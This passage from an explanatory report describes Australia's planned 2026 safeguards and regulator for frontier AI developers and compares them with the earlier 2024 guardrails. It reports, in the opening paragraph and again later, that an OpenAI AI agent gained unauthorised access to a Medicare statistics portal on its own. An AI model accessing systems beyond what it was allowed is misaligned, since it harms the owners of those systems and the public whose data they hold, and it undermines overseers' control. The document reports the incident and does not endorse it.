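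An incident involving OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, drew attention to the frontier tier. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's AI agents gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a data portal linked to Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* (2026). The government commissioned a rapid review in September, after OpenAI reported the incident.

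On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory safeguards for frontier AI companies and a regulator to enforce them. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and notify the government quickly of incidents. They would also have to assess risks and keep publishing or disclosing details of their safety and security frameworks, according to White. Companies that failed to comply could face significant penalties.

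Albanese also said that the government had accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review. According to Xinhua, one of these was to *consider* mandatory reporting of cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, along with criminal penalties for the worst breaches. The government has since committed to incident reporting, but accepting a recommendation to consider criminal penalties does not commit it to introducing them.

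None of this is law yet. The safeguards will form part of the government's planned Australian AI Standards legislation, according to Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting*. The government announced those standards in July, mainly for large data centres and AI training, and expected to legislate them early in 2027, according to the Australian Labor Party's release *AI in Australia's interests*. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that the government had still not set a date for introducing the bill on the day of the November announcement.

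### How the new duties differ from the guardrails

The 2024 guardrails depended mostly on how an organisation used AI, but the 2026 safeguards would apply to developers of the most technologically advanced models, whatever their customers do with them.

The two proposals overlap for those developers, because the guardrails would also have required makers of general-purpose models to test for dangerous abilities. In some ways the new duties are stricter. Guardrail 10 might have let a developer assess its own work, but a frontier company would have to give independent evaluators access. Guardrail 8 would have required deployers to report incidents to the developer, while the new duty would require the developer to report them to the government. That addresses the Medicare incident more directly, because it was the developer that had something to report.

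Like the standalone act, the new regime would have its own statute and regulator, but it would cover far fewer companies. It may even satisfy the Productivity Commission's test for a last resort. Australian law already prohibits unauthorised access to computers, but the offence depends on what a person knew and intended, so it is hard to apply when a model breaks in without being told to. The government's division between everyday and frontier risks resembles the one the Gradient Institute proposed in 2023.

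The government has not revived the guardrails for high-risk uses. A vendor of recruitment software would have new duties only if it also developed frontier models. If it built its tool on another company's frontier model, that company would have to submit the model for evaluation. But evaluators looking for security flaws or dangerous abilities might never check how the model ranks job applicants. The employer would still have to comply with discrimination law, but no AI-specific law would require anyone to test the tool for bias.
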